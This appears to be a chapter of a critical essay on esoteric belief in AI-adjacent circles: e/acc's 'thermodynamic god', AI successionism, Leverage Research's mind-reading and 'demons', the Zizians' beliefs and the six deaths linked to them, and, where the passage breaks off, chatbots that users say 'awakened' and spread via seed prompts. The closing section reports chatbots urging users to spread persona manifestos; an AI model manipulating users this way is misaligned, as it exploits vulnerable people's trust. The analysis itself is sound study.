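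Verdon and Bayeslord base their argument on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and releasing that energy. The two founders treated life, markets and AI as further products of this tendency, since an industrial civilization uses far more energy than a forest. Adherents call the tendency the "thermodynamic god". Verdon and Bayeslord concluded that people should follow the "will of the universe" and grow as fast as possible.

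England's proposal is a scientific hypothesis that researchers can test with simulations and experiments. The accelerationist conclusion does not follow from it, because a physical tendency does not establish what people should do. Wildfires also release energy very quickly, but that does not make them desirable. If a government slowed AI down, that would obey the laws of thermodynamics too, so no event could count as evidence against the claim that the universe favors acceleration.

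The defense that e/acc's god is a joke fits how its adherents behave. They start companies, invest and campaign against regulation, but unlike the few churches founded to worship AI, they hold no services. A hostile physicist can read their whole argument and reply to it without initiation or private experience. The argument is bad reasoning from public evidence, not esoteric belief. The joke is still useful to them, because it makes a disputed policy that benefits AI investors sound like a law of nature.

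### Should AI replace humanity?

Some accelerationists think that AI should eventually succeed human beings. Noys writes that e/acc wants to spread human consciousness through the universe, "or whatever replaces that consciousness". Its founders wrote in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis for intelligence. Land wrote more bluntly in "Meltdown" that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Pax Americana's 2026 profile *Nick Land*, written for Blaze Media's conservative magazine, still introduces him as the philosopher who questions whether the future needs people.

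The idea does not depend on Land. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed machine descendants in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The idea's best-known current advocate is Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He allowed that the successors might be augmented humans instead of AI, and suggested that we could be as proud of them as of our own children.

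The last step is the weakest. The most intelligent people do not usually run countries, and a system far more intelligent than its makers might still have goals that they chose. The first step shows only that an agreement to stop would be difficult. But Sutton's argument is public and open to these objections, and he does not rely on any hidden source of knowledge.

Whether succession would be good is a separate question, and much depends on whether the successors would be conscious, because a universe full of machines that feel nothing might contain nothing of value. Nobody yet knows how to test a machine for consciousness. A successionist who admits this is openly taking an enormous moral risk, but one who claimed to have felt the machine's inner life, and told doubters they were not yet ready to feel it, would be drifting toward esoteric belief.

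## Leverage Research, 2011 to 2019

Some staff at Leverage Research, a nonprofit in Oakland, California, came to believe they could feel what was in a colleague's mind, sometimes from several feet away. They also feared that harmful "intention objects", which some called demons, could pass from one mind to another. Leverage had started in 2011 with a theory of psychology that made predictions anyone could check. Most of its staff had scientific or mathematical training, and many came from the rationalist community or effective altruism.

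Much of the evidence comes from two writers with ties to the people involved. For *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, Laurenson (2026) interviewed former staff, most of whom are named, and hired professional fact-checkers. Laurenson is friends with several of the former staff, gave a toast when two of them married, and describes sensing something "demonic" around some of them.

For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people with links to several groups around the rationalist community, including Leverage. Brennan is a rationalist, and the ten included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. They were probably franker with Brennan than they would have been with a stranger. But interviews with ten acquaintances, most of them anonymous and spread across several groups, cannot show how common the things they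 described were.

### A plan to improve the world

Geoff Anders, who founded Leverage, had a doctorate in philosophy and a life plan that he drew as about ten connected boxes. The first read "Answer all philosophical questions" and the last "Improve the world as much as possible". He thought the main obstacle to solving the world's worst problems was a poor understanding of human behavior, rather than a lack of money or technology. With this pitch he raised $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire and early funder of effective altruism, and then several hundred thousand dollars from the investor Peter Thiel.

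Leverage helped build effective altruism. In 2013 it created EA Global, the movement's first community conference, and held it in the house where its staff lived. In the summer of 2016 about twenty people, mostly of undergraduate age, spent about three months in Leverage's building for the Pareto Fellowship, a program taught by staff from Leverage and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the comments on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous 2021 post, one fellow complains that the program involved psychological experimentation without informed consent and that some fellows learned of Leverage's role only when they arrived. Another commenter thinks most fellows found it very useful, but also "weird and sketchy".

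The technology Leverage placed its hopes in was a set of techniques for changing minds. Early on, most of the staff ruled out AI as a field because they concluded that nobody could pursue it safely. They hoped instead to learn why a few people, such as Elon Musk, achieve so much more than others, and to train more people like them. In 2017 Anders promised Thiel that Leverage would find or create ten "masters" of a discipline within three years. This hope was only loosely millenarian, since Anders set no date for a better world and had concluded from the history of revolutions that sudden change usually ends badly.

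### Connection Theory and charting

According to Anders's Connection Theory, people have certain basic goals and act as they do because they believe their actions will serve those goals. Ending an unwanted habit therefore requires finding and changing the belief that makes it seem useful.

In early comments on the forum LessWrong, Anders argued that outsiders could prove such predictions wrong, and gave one about himself. For at least two years he had wasted one to three hours a day on internet news. His chart implied that he would stop if he found another way to learn about the world that did not interfere with his other goals. In January 2009 he found one, and stopped. He conceded that willpower might explain this equally well. He also said that he believed the theory to be false and cared about whether it was useful. Engineers often use theories that are only roughly right, but they find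 out quickly when a bridge cracks, and Leverage needed a similarly quick way to find its errors.

Anders proposed one such test. He had worked more than thirteen hours a day for over two years, which he credited to the theory, and he expected others to manage the same. If they couldn't, he wrote, it would be "obvious to us and everyone else".

Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) explains how the staff put the theory to work:

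1. A researcher asked, "What is an action you take?" and then, repeatedly, "What is good about that?" The answers became boxes joined by arrows, leading from the action to a basic goal. Leverage called this charting.
2. The researcher asked, "Do you have the ability to do that?", to find out where the person felt powerless.
3. To separate real beliefs from things people merely say, the person held a firm intention to tell the truth and stated a proposition, and often its opposite too. A smooth delivery or a feeling of resonance counted as belief, and hesitation or a shrug counted against it. This was belief reporting.
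4. The researcher predicted from the chart which information would change a belief, supplied it, and then checked the person's belief reports and behavior.

Nevin Freeman, one of the first employees, used charting to examine the unease he felt when walking past strangers. He and a colleague traced it to his beliefs about who society considers creepy. After they talked these beliefs over, he felt a wave of relaxation and was less anxious in public.

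The final check on behavior was good because other people can see whether someone has stopped playing video games. But the fastest check was another belief report, so the same inner feeling was used both to diagnose the problem and to confirm the cure. People can hesitate over a sentence for reasons other than disbelief, such as embarrassment. Brennan writes that someone who belief-reported not loving their partner could end the relationship over a passing irritation.

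Some results looked impressive but had other possible explanations. Staff charted their beliefs about the computer game Super Hexagon and got higher scores, though practice also raises scores. A researcher who had suffered from cluster headaches since the age of seven charted her beliefs in 2016 and told Laurenson eight years later that the headaches were much better. Cluster headaches can also ease by themselves, and one case is not enough to tell whether the charting helped.

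The sessions, which the staff called "debugging", could be punishing. Brennan's interviewees described some that lasted six to ten hours, run by trainers who couldn't sleep because of panic attacks from their own sessions. Some people shook for hours or screamed without knowing why. By 2016, Leverage's recruiters were reading recruits a list of side effects that included severe depression, paranoia and nightmares.

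### Bodywork and reading minds

In 2015 one of Leverage's funders introduced some of the staff to Anna-Lisa Adelberg, who ran a school of energy healing. Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories, expected "complete hippie nonsense". By the end of a group session the next day he had twitched and fallen into a trance, and colleagues he thought of as unemotional were weeping. Several of them enrolled in Adelberg's two-year program, at about $10,000 each. Two years later the same funder sent Leverage a man whom Laurenson calls "David", who practiced bodywork, a kind of therapeutic touch. Leverage made him a visiting lecturer.

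Alterman was ready to trust such experiences partly because of a thought experiment from Anders, who had asked him to imagine taking a pill, floating off the ground and coming down five minutes later, then taking a second pill with the same result. Would he need a controlled trial to believe it? Alterman and others concluded that researchers who look for very large effects can do without control groups. This works for floating, because people never float otherwise and a bystander could film it. But tears, trembling and relief don't show that the theory behind a treatment is right, since William Sargant's soldiers had recovered just as well after reliving scenes that never happened.

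The staff then combined bodywork with charting. One colleague asked the questions while another touched the subject to sense hidden beliefs. Anders recalled resting a hand on someone and vividly imagining a warehouse with conveyor belts. When he described it, two colleagues exclaimed that they had found a warehouse there too. To rule out coincidence or a hint from an earlier conversation, each of them would have had to write down what they saw before anyone spoke.

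Leverage called this kind of sensing an "intention read" and held that some people could do it remotely. By Leverage's account, when two readers disagreed, one would look for a "lens element", a concept fixed in the other's attention that distorted the reading, and their readings agreed more often once it was gone. Agreement is much weaker evidence when two people reach it by correcting each other than when they have not conferred. In the same document, Leverage criticizes Freud's followers because they could not agree on what a given mind contained.

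If two "sensitized" people could not attend to the same thing, the researchers blamed incompatible intentions. John Murray Spear's telepathic telegraph had also depended on "sensitized" people, and in both cases a failure could be blamed on the person instead of the method.

Freeman proposed that colleagues who claimed to read people at a distance test this by saying whether anyone was behind a wall. They brought him other examples, but he could always think of an ordinary way they might have got the information. He still thinks they were on to something real. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Leverage Research* list Freeman as a board member, so he is not a neutral witness, and his doubts carry more weight than his optimism.

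### How the demons became real

According to Brennan, the researchers first used "demons" as a metaphor. They thought mental processes could pass between people through fleeting facial expressions and other signals that nobody consciously notices. That idea is reasonable, and psychologists could test much of it with video recordings. Over time, many of the researchers became convinced that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious.

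Most of the change happened in 2018. On 4 July Emily Crotteau, a biology and mathematics graduate whom colleagues thought especially gifted at bodywork, called a meeting about its safety. Her colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis and rashes after sessions, and she recommended slowing down. Anders rebuked her soon afterward. Crotteau says he accused her of making others less willing to experiment, while Anders says he thought she and her friends were trying to "monopolize" bodywork. In both accounts, Anders treated a safety warning as a problem with the person who gave it. Laurenson adds that bodywork impressed funders quickly, and Anders still owed Thiel ten masters.

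That summer an employee came to Crotteau afraid that "things" would attack, and asked her to teach "occlumency", the Harry Potter books' term for closing the mind to intruders. Others carried iron nails or kept crystals that a visiting bodyworker had arranged. Crotteau read a 1930 manual by the occultist Dion Fortune. Many reasoned that occult traditions might be useful frameworks even if they were false. In November Anders gave an internal talk about "magic" and the group's research.

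Leverage's staff borrowed from the cultic milieu around them, as Hubbard's early followers had done. Energy healing had long been common in the Bay Area, and The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* describes how parts of the rationalist scene grew more open to ritual and Tarot in the late 2010s.

The last months of 2018 became known inside Leverage as the "Intention War". Some subgroups had decided that intention objects were contagious. James Dama, who had a doctorate in chemical physics and experience modelling diseases, developed a "virus model" in which a mind reproduces what it has absorbed. He met representatives of the subgroups to share evidence, and they tried to make people immune by treating the psychological weakness that seemed to make them susceptible to each contagion.

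Tee Barnett's colleagues told him that he was passing on objects without knowing it, and they held to this whether or not he could sense anything. When they asked him to avoid a good friend, he refused and left the subgroup. Barnett later compared the situation to a dispute between someone who believes in germs and a sick person who doesn't. But doctors could show microbes to people who doubted they existed, while at Leverage the only evidence was what people who were already convinced felt, and Barnett's failure to feel anything could not count against their claim.

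Similar reasoning spread into ordinary life. When three women had nightmares in which someone resembling the same colleague harmed them, Crotteau and others wondered whether that person was causing the dreams unconsciously, a suspicion the colleague could not have disproved by denying it. Brennan reports that even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about demons and magic. Beliefs varied a good deal, and some staff never accepted any of this.

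In practical terms, Leverage was more clearly a high-demand group than any of the earlier ones, and many of its staff could not easily get away from each other. Many lived in buildings that its leaders controlled, and some had visas that depended on their jobs. Leverage handled meals, transport and mail, and colleagues acted as each other's therapists and often dated each other. Anders had relationships with employees and hid one from another partner on the staff, which he called "the worst thing I've done".

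The arrangement suited some people. A former employee who posts as prevlev anon saw a counselor outside Leverage and discussed its research with two outside partners. By this account, the information policy protected personal information and required permission only to publish research online or take on long-term clients. But Brennan describes research groups that hid their work even from each other. Both accounts may be right, since a frightened subgroup can be more secretive than the written policy requires. Because of the secrecy, the calmer groups could not check what the others were doing.

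### The break-up and the arguments since

On 30 June 2019 Anders told the assembled staff that their network of projects "had ceased to fulfill its function". He wept as he took their photographs off the wall where he displayed everyone's position. Nearly 45 people had belonged to the network at its peak.

Brennan writes that Leverage broke into factions that fought each other through occult rituals. Laurenson gives a more complicated chronology, in which the Intention War was winding down by early 2019, but people remained suspicious and several subgroups were looking for money elsewhere. Anders traces his decision to a talk with a leader of the psychology program, who seemed "miserable".

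The public heard little until October 2021, when Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published a long essay. In passages Laurenson quotes, Curzi describes months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and says she prayed for hours on most nights to get rid of "demons" she thought she had caught from colleagues. She adds that she felt real effects from them. Readers also quoted her accusation that Anders had asked departing staff to sign an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of Leverage.

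Anders replied within days, apologized and called Curzi's essay "basically honest". He blamed arrogance, especially his own, and wrote that "blocking out society made room for extreme and harmful narratives". Some of Curzi's former colleagues are grateful to her but dispute particulars, such as her description of "séances". Curzi also believed at least one person had suffered a "psychic break". Laurenson found the person Curzi most likely meant, who denies it, and a former boss who says the person worked normally throughout.

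Leverage then ran its own inquiry, which LessWrong's *Leverage Research* quotes at length. Matthew Fallshaw, a board member of an affiliated training company, contacted 45 current and former members and interviewed 15. Almost all of the 15 described their time as positive overall. Most disagreed with Curzi's general picture but thought she was honestly describing her own experience. The inquiry estimated that three to five people had had very negative experiences. The true number may well be higher, because two-thirds of those contacted gave no interview and the people hurt most had the least reason to talk to a colleague of Anders. Crotteau and Dama, who took part, say the result "whitewashed" what happened.

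Leverage still exists, with a handful of staff who don't live together. In its 2024 summary, it still claims mind-reading but describes it in scientific terms, as an "ecology" of minds joined by "high-bandwidth non-verbal communication". It adds that the steadiest evidence will come from new researchers who explore similar avenues. This means confirming the claims by taking up the practice, although Freeman's wall would be an easier test.

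### Outside goals and inward-looking groups

Brennan compares groups inside Leverage and finds that those with a goal in the outside world tended to work reasonably well. The clearest example is the team behind Reserve, a cryptocurrency company that Freeman still runs. The groups that spent ten hours at a time debugging each other had a reputation, even within Leverage, for being more like cults. Brennan thinks an external goal keeps beliefs tied to reality because a team either reaches it or does not, and that without one beliefs can drift in any direction.

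Steadier people may have chosen the practical projects, but Dama's case counts against this as a full explanation. He moved to California to join a startup incubator, which soon collapsed, and then went to work in the psychology program, expecting to stay only a short time. Brennan also reports, however, that Leverage rarely fired anyone and moved people who were a poor fit from group to group, so the troubled groups may have collected people who were already struggling. Practical work did not always prevent esoteric beliefs. When some of the Reserve team and their colleagues went to Davos in 2019, several thought they perceived "predatory energy manipulation" at events there.

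The other groups in Brennan's study help to test the idea. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, was meant to recruit talented young rationalists. Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, and got out of bed each morning believing that the future of the universe depended on it. Brennan writes that the community helped him learn real skills, become less depressed and become more stable. People Brennan asked about daily life in such groups recalled learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing games that train players to judge how certain they should be. Blume was as vulnerable as many people at Leverage and believed as strongly in the mission, so vulnerability and grand beliefs are not enough to ruin a group.

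The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which rationalists founded in Berkeley in 2012, looks like a harder case, because it aimed to improve people's thinking. Anders taught there as a guest until 2014. CFAR mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that did not seem to help. This was a weak test, since people often feel better after an hour of friendly attention, but the volunteers could go home and say that nothing had happened. But Brennan says that CFAR sometimes blurred the line between teaching, management and therapy. Its former curriculum director declined an invitation to a staff event about its past mistakes because he could not believe that he would be welcome or safe there.

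Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, fits the comparison least well. Its members had a concrete goal, which was to build a camp in the desert every year. One man who had spent years in a dead-end job ran a team of a dozen there, and was good at it. Yet interviewees described coerced drug-taking and sexual boundary violations, and Brennan calls the camp's leader, Brent Dill, an alleged rapist. Dill was supposed to have the deepest insight into the group's shared ideas, which came partly from the roleplaying game *Mage: The Ascension*. He taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, and he could always find or invent such a motive for people outside the group. Building the camp did not test whether he was right about people. If a follower objected to something he had done, he would consult several others and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

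## The Zizians and the Berkeley AI safety scene

In October 2021, days after Zoe Curzi published her essay about Leverage, Jessica Taylor wrote about her own breakdown. Taylor had been a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded to work on making advanced AI safe, and she knew many people at CFAR.

The Zizians, who came out of the same circles, are a group of about ten people whom the authorities link to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Outsiders named them after Ziz LaSota, whose blog set out many of their ideas. According to Courthouse News' *Lawyers for Jack 'Ziz' LaSota seek competency review* (2026), LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

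### Breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR

Taylor's post, *My Experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, describes a psychotic break in late 2017 that put her in hospital. She came to believe that she was evil and had damaged the world with demonic powers. She thought life at MIRI had contributed, because researchers kept secrets even from each other, colleagues thought AI might end the world within a few years, and some feared that publishing the wrong idea would help cause this. She also wrote that several others in the same circles had had breakdowns.

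Many readers disputed Taylor's explanation. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with rationalists, replied that the breakdowns were concentrated in one circle of friends, which he accused of encouraging people to take psychedelics and throw off their ordinary assumptions. The man he placed at the center of the circle denied the accusation. After the two talked, Alexander reported that they agreed on one point, that a group of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network. Taylor did not accept his account of her case.

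About three in a hundred people have a psychotic episode at some point, often for the first time as young adults, so some cases would occur by chance in a network of several hundred people in their twenties. A cluster among friends in a single year is harder to explain by chance. But friends share drugs, sleepless nights and worries as well as an employer, and nobody has compared these people with similar young people elsewhere.

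Anna Salamon, who helped found CFAR, had already offered a more general explanation in January 2020, in a post called *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*. People keep steady partly through habits they could not defend in a debate. They take weekends off, stay close to their families, and refuse to do something drastic even when they can't find the flaw in an argument for it. The case for AI risk leads to a very strange conclusion with enormous stakes. Some people who accept it stop trusting these habits too, because they had not seen the danger of AI through common sense.

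Salamon had seen this happen to people she was trying to help. Some could no longer see why hobbies or friendships should matter if the world was about to end, and some lost track of what they wanted. She relied on her own impressions, but she is more believable because she was criticizing the effects of her own organization's work. Her argument does not depend on whether the warnings about AI are correct, because a true conclusion can unsettle people as badly as a false one.

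It also suggests a way into esoteric belief. Someone who has learned to ignore the thought "that sounds crazy" has lost the quickest reason to reject the next strange idea. They must examine each one on its merits, which takes time and usually requires other people who disagree.

### LaSota's break with the organizations

LaSota, who is from Alaska, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI, according to Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025). She attended CFAR events, and she and her friends tried to avoid the region's rents by living on boats, including an old tugboat.

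She came to believe that the organizations had betrayed their principles. Among other things, she accused MIRI of paying off a blackmailer, which its own theories of rational choice advised against, and CFAR of discriminating against transgender women. The organizations' defenders rejected the charges.

In November 2019, LaSota and three others, wearing robes and masks, blocked the entrances to a Sonoma County campground where CFAR was holding a reunion. Police arrested all four, who later accused officers of mistreating them. Among them were Emma Borhanian, a former Google engineer, and Alexander Leatham, a promising mathematician. According to Open Vallejo (2025), a local investigative news outlet, Leatham's life began to unravel with this arrest.

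Authorities allege that LaSota faked her death in 2022 to escape the charges from the protest. By that year she and several friends were living in box trucks on a lot in Vallejo that belonged to a landlord named Curtis Lind.

### Two minds in one head

LaSota taught that each half of the brain is a separate person. The two could differ in gender, and one could be "good" while the other was not. She counted herself among the very few people who were good in both halves. Jay Barmann, in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering Her Parents* (2026), adds that she believed transgender women in particular had intellectual and moral gifts.

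The theory started from real science. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibers between the brain's hemispheres, and in experiments with these patients, one hand sometimes acted on information that the speaking hemisphere did not have. In an intact brain, about two hundred million nerve fibers connect the hemispheres, and no experiment has shown that either has its own moral character.

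Members tried to bring out the two halves by putting one hemisphere to sleep while the other stayed awake. Dolphins and some birds sleep this way, but the closest effect researchers have found in humans is much weaker. On the first night in a strange place, one hemisphere sleeps a little more lightly than the other. A sleep laboratory could have checked the group's claim in one night with electrodes on a member's scalp. Critics in the rationalist community thought the practice was just sleep deprivation, which can cause confusion and hallucinations by itself.

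Only someone trained in the theory could judge whether a person's left half was good, and no laboratory could test that judgment. Believers could also use the theory to explain its failures. When a blogger who had explored these ideas with LaSota died by suicide in 2018, an outsider might have seen a reason to stop, but LaSota attributed the death to a conflict between the two halves.

This was the group's clearest drift toward esoteric belief. The group had the same hopes and fears about AI as the wider AI safety community, and others could dispute those views.

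### Animals and absolute morality

LaSota believed that animals are people and that slaughtering them is mass murder. Barmann connects the group's strict veganism to its expectation that AI will take over the Earth, since humans who want mercy from a stronger mind should first show it to weaker ones. LaSota also called herself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*, and Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* (2025) describes a "vegan Sith" ideology.

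Philosophers have publicly defended animal rights for decades, and anyone can object to the argument about showing mercy to the weak. But the Zizians' absolutism made advice from outsiders easy to dismiss, because if eating meat is murder, nearly every landlord, parent and police officer is a murderer. Most vegans who think slaughter is a grave wrong still deal peacefully with people who disagree.

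### Why always fighting back does not work

The group's most dangerous idea came from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Yudkowsky had worked on cases in which other people can predict what you will do. Suppose a blackmailer will threaten you only if he expects you to pay. If you would never pay, and he can tell, he leaves you alone. You are therefore better off with a policy of refusing, even though paying might look cheaper once you have been threatened.

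According to Brennan, whose study also covers the Zizians, the group took this to mean that one should always escalate when threatened, whatever the consequences. The policy still applies after someone makes a threat, because a promise to fight deters nobody if it lapses when fighting becomes too harmful. By this reasoning, one should fight even when the fight is hopeless.

If a person loses 1 unit by yielding to a threat and 100 by fighting it, someone who receives 100 threats and always yields loses 100 units. A policy of always fighting is better only if it deters more than 99 percent of those threats. If it deters 95 percent, the person still has five fights and loses 500 units, five times as much as by always yielding.

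In general, the policy must deter a share of threats greater than 1 − *y*/*f*, where *y* is the loss from yielding and *f* the loss from fighting. If a fight could end in death or life in prison, *f* might be 10,000 times *y*, and the policy would have to deter more than 99.99 percent of threats. The calculation already includes the extra threats that people attract by yielding, because it starts from the number that a known yielder would receive.

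Deterrence on that scale is possible only if the people making threats know about the policy, believe it, and would give up because of it. But police officers who expect a suspect to resist still carry out the warrant, and they bring more officers.

In January 2025 two members of the group drew the attention of federal officers in Vermont by wearing black tactical clothing, with a gun visible in a holster, and the officers watched them for days. A month later a landowner in Maryland gave LaSota and two others until morning to move their trucks off his land, and then called the police. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) quotes a trooper explaining that the man called because he "was afraid what would happen if he asked you guys to leave."

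The rule also treats every kind of pressure as blackmail. A landlord who evicts a tenant over rent wants the property back, and would want it back even from a tenant who never yields. Refusing a demand also doesn't require attacking the person who makes it. The target of blackmail can decline to pay, go to the police or publish the secret first, and would lose much less than 100 by doing any of these.

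This was bad reasoning from premises that anyone could check, unlike the theory of the hemispheres. No court has yet heard evidence that the reasoning guided any of the attacks.

### The six deaths

On 13 November 2022, shortly before Lind was due to evict the group, several of its members allegedly attacked him with knives and a sword. The sword went through his chest, and he lost an eye. Lind shot Borhanian dead and wounded Leatham. Prosecutors charged Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian, because California law can hold attackers responsible when their victim kills one of them in self-defense.

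On 31 December 2022 someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko, aged 72 and 69, at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. It was the thirtieth birthday of their daughter Michelle, a friend of LaSota's who was living in Vermont. Michelle had studied bioinformatics and held research internships at children's hospitals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *From NASA intern to national fugitive* (2025) describes how she came to the group through online chatrooms.

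ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) gives the prosecutor's account. Zajko had been estranged from her parents for about a year. Hours before the killings, her mother texted that she was sorry for the rift and got no answer. A neighbor's doorbell camera then recorded a car arriving and a voice shouting "Mom!" In January 2023, police briefly detained Zajko, LaSota and a friend, Daniel Blank, at a hotel near Philadelphia. Prosecutors charged LaSota with obstructing the investigation, and she disappeared while on bail.

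For most of the next two years the group kept out of sight. Barmann reports that Zajko and Ophelia Bauckholt, a German mathematician who had made a lot of money as a trader in New York, supported it financially. Bauckholt broke off contact with her friends in 2023 and appears to have paid the rent on two houses in North Carolina.

On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed Lind, 82, to death outside his property. The day before, the district attorney had described him as the only eyewitness to the 2022 attack. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, with killing Lind to stop him from testifying. Snyder pleaded not guilty (Hopkins, 2025).

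Three days later, border agents in northern Vermont stopped a car carrying Bauckholt and Teresa Youngblut, a computer science student who had applied for a marriage license with Snyder two months earlier. The government says that Youngblut drew a pistol and fired without warning. It says another agent shot back, wounding Youngblut, and then killed Bauckholt as she reached for a gun. Agent David Maland died of a single wound to the neck.

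Youngblut's lawyer gives a different account in a court motion described in Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). He says agents forced the two out of the car after 36 minutes and that "shots were fired, including by at least one Border Patrol Agent." He also asks the court to order that the contents of officers' private phones be preserved.

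### The prosecutions

Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Blank in Maryland on 16 February 2025, the day after the Associated Press published an article on the six deaths. The state charged them with trespassing and with gun and drug offenses. VTDigger (2025) counted 12 charges against LaSota, 15 against Blank and 17 against Zajko. The court postponed their trial from February to June 2026 after Zajko dismissed her lawyer. According to *'Zizian' cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026), a court then released Blank on $15,000 bail, on condition that he live alone and wear a GPS tracker.

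LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing firearms as a fugitive. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland says the weapons included a .50 caliber rifle. She has pleaded not guilty and argues that the charge violates her right to bear arms. In March 2026 her lawyer told the judge that she could not follow the proceedings and had accused a judge of belonging to an organized crime ring. The judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation, although LaSota said she wanted to represent herself.

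Fenton (2026) reported in November that the alleged leader of the Zizian cult will represent herself in her federal prosecution in Maryland. American courts allow this only for defendants competent to stand trial, so the judge has presumably found her competent.

On 24 June 2026, prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Zajko with murdering her parents. The district attorney admitted that there was no "smoking gun" but said her guilt was beyond doubt, whether or not she fired. She allegedly drafted a list of mistakes made during the killings (Law & Crime, 2026). He believes that others took part but said that "we do not know who her co-conspirators were" (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*).

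By early December 2026, the press had reported no conviction for any of the six deaths. The table shows each defendant's latest reported legal status.

| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao | Murder of Borhanian, attempted murder of Lind (California) | Lawyer says not guilty; case suspended in December 2025 over competency, and still suspended in February 2026 (WHYY) |
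| Alexander Leatham | Same as Dao | Awaiting trial in February 2026 after several postponements (WHYY) |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind (California), which could carry the death penalty | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial in February 2026 (WHYY) |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland, assault on two other agents, gun charges (federal, Vermont) | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty; no deadline for pretrial motions in July 2026 (Vermont Business Magazine) |
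| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents (Pennsylvania); lying to a gun dealer (federal, Vermont); gun, drug and trespassing charges (Maryland) | Denies the murders; in jail in Maryland in June 2026, with the state charges there still pending (ABC News) |
| Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing charges (Maryland) | On bail since February 2026; charges pending in June (ABC News) |
| Ziz LaSota | Gun possession by a fugitive (federal, Maryland); gun, drug and trespassing charges (Maryland); obstruction (Pennsylvania) | Will represent herself in the federal case, as of November 2026 (Fenton) |

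Several defendants say they are being persecuted. Leatham told a California court, "This is a show trial to coordinate the genocide of transgender people." LaSota also spoke of genocide at her federal arraignment. Zajko wrote in an open letter in April 2025, "I didn't murder my parents," and complained that newspapers made her friends sound like "the Manson family." In court filings, she has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. She also claims that police arrested the group in Maryland to stop them from clearing Youngblut, whom she considers innocent.

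### Belief, coercion, isolation and illness

The group's beliefs explain some of these deaths better than others. The rule of always fighting back fits the attack on Lind and the Vermont shooting, if they happened as prosecutors say. It does not fit the killing of the Zajkos, since Rita Zajko had just apologized to her daughter. Killing a witness has an ordinary criminal motive that doesn't depend on the group's beliefs. Courthouse News calls the Zizians an "anti-AI group", but nobody has accused them of killing anyone for working on AI. The great majority of people who worry about AI, refuse to eat animals, or would refuse to pay a blackmailer never hurt anyone.

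The evidence of coercion is thin. The authorities call LaSota the group's apparent leader, but they haven't charged her with causing any of the deaths. An anonymous website that warned rationalists about her years earlier accused her of wearing people down with the sleep practice. Youngblut's parents told Seattle police in 2024 that their daughter had cut them off and might be in a controlling relationship. Zajko and Bauckholt may have paid the group's bills under pressure, or out of loyalty to friends in trouble. Shared housing, pooled money and lost family ties are signs of a high-demand group, but few former members have said publicly what they would have lost by leaving.

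Illness is the hardest explanation to judge from outside. A medical expert for the defense found that Dao had catatonia and anorexia, and the prosecutor replied that Dao was still fit for trial. LaSota's lawyer also raised the possibility of mental illness. These arguments are about fitness for trial after months or years in jail, so they offer little evidence of anyone's state of mind when the killings happened. Taylor had a psychotic break in the same social world and harmed nobody. Lack of sleep could have impaired the judgment of members who were not ill, but nobody knows how much they were sleeping in 2022 or 2025.

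Isolation is the best documented of the four factors, and the group's clashes with outsiders made it worse. The arrests in 2019 led to criminal charges and a final break with the people who had known the members longest. After her alleged faked death, LaSota could not take an ordinary job or sign a lease under her own name. After the attack on Lind, two friends were in jail, and by 2024 the rest were moving between remote land and rented houses. Fewer and fewer people could tell them that their ideas about threats were wrong, while their legal troubles brought more visits from the police. Plenty of isolated groups stay peaceful, so isolation probably mattered because of what these people already believed about giving in. Prosecutors do not have to prove a motive, so even the trials may not settle how much each factor contributed.

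## Spiralism and revelations from chatbots

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT users began announcing on Reddit that their chatbots had woken up, chosen names, and wanted them to spread the news. Many of these conversations turned to the same symbol, a spiral that stood for consciousness and growth, although most of the users had never heard of each other. Unlike the Zizians, whose ideas had hardened within a small circle of friends, most of these users had only a chatbot to talk to.

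### What Lopez found on Reddit

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes a typical case. A casual ChatGPT user reports having "awakened" it, sometimes after pasting in a "seed", a short prompt that another user posted for this purpose. The user then posts a long manifesto, written by the chatbot, on several forums to introduce its persona. The two call themselves a "dyad", and the user gradually stops posting about their older interests.

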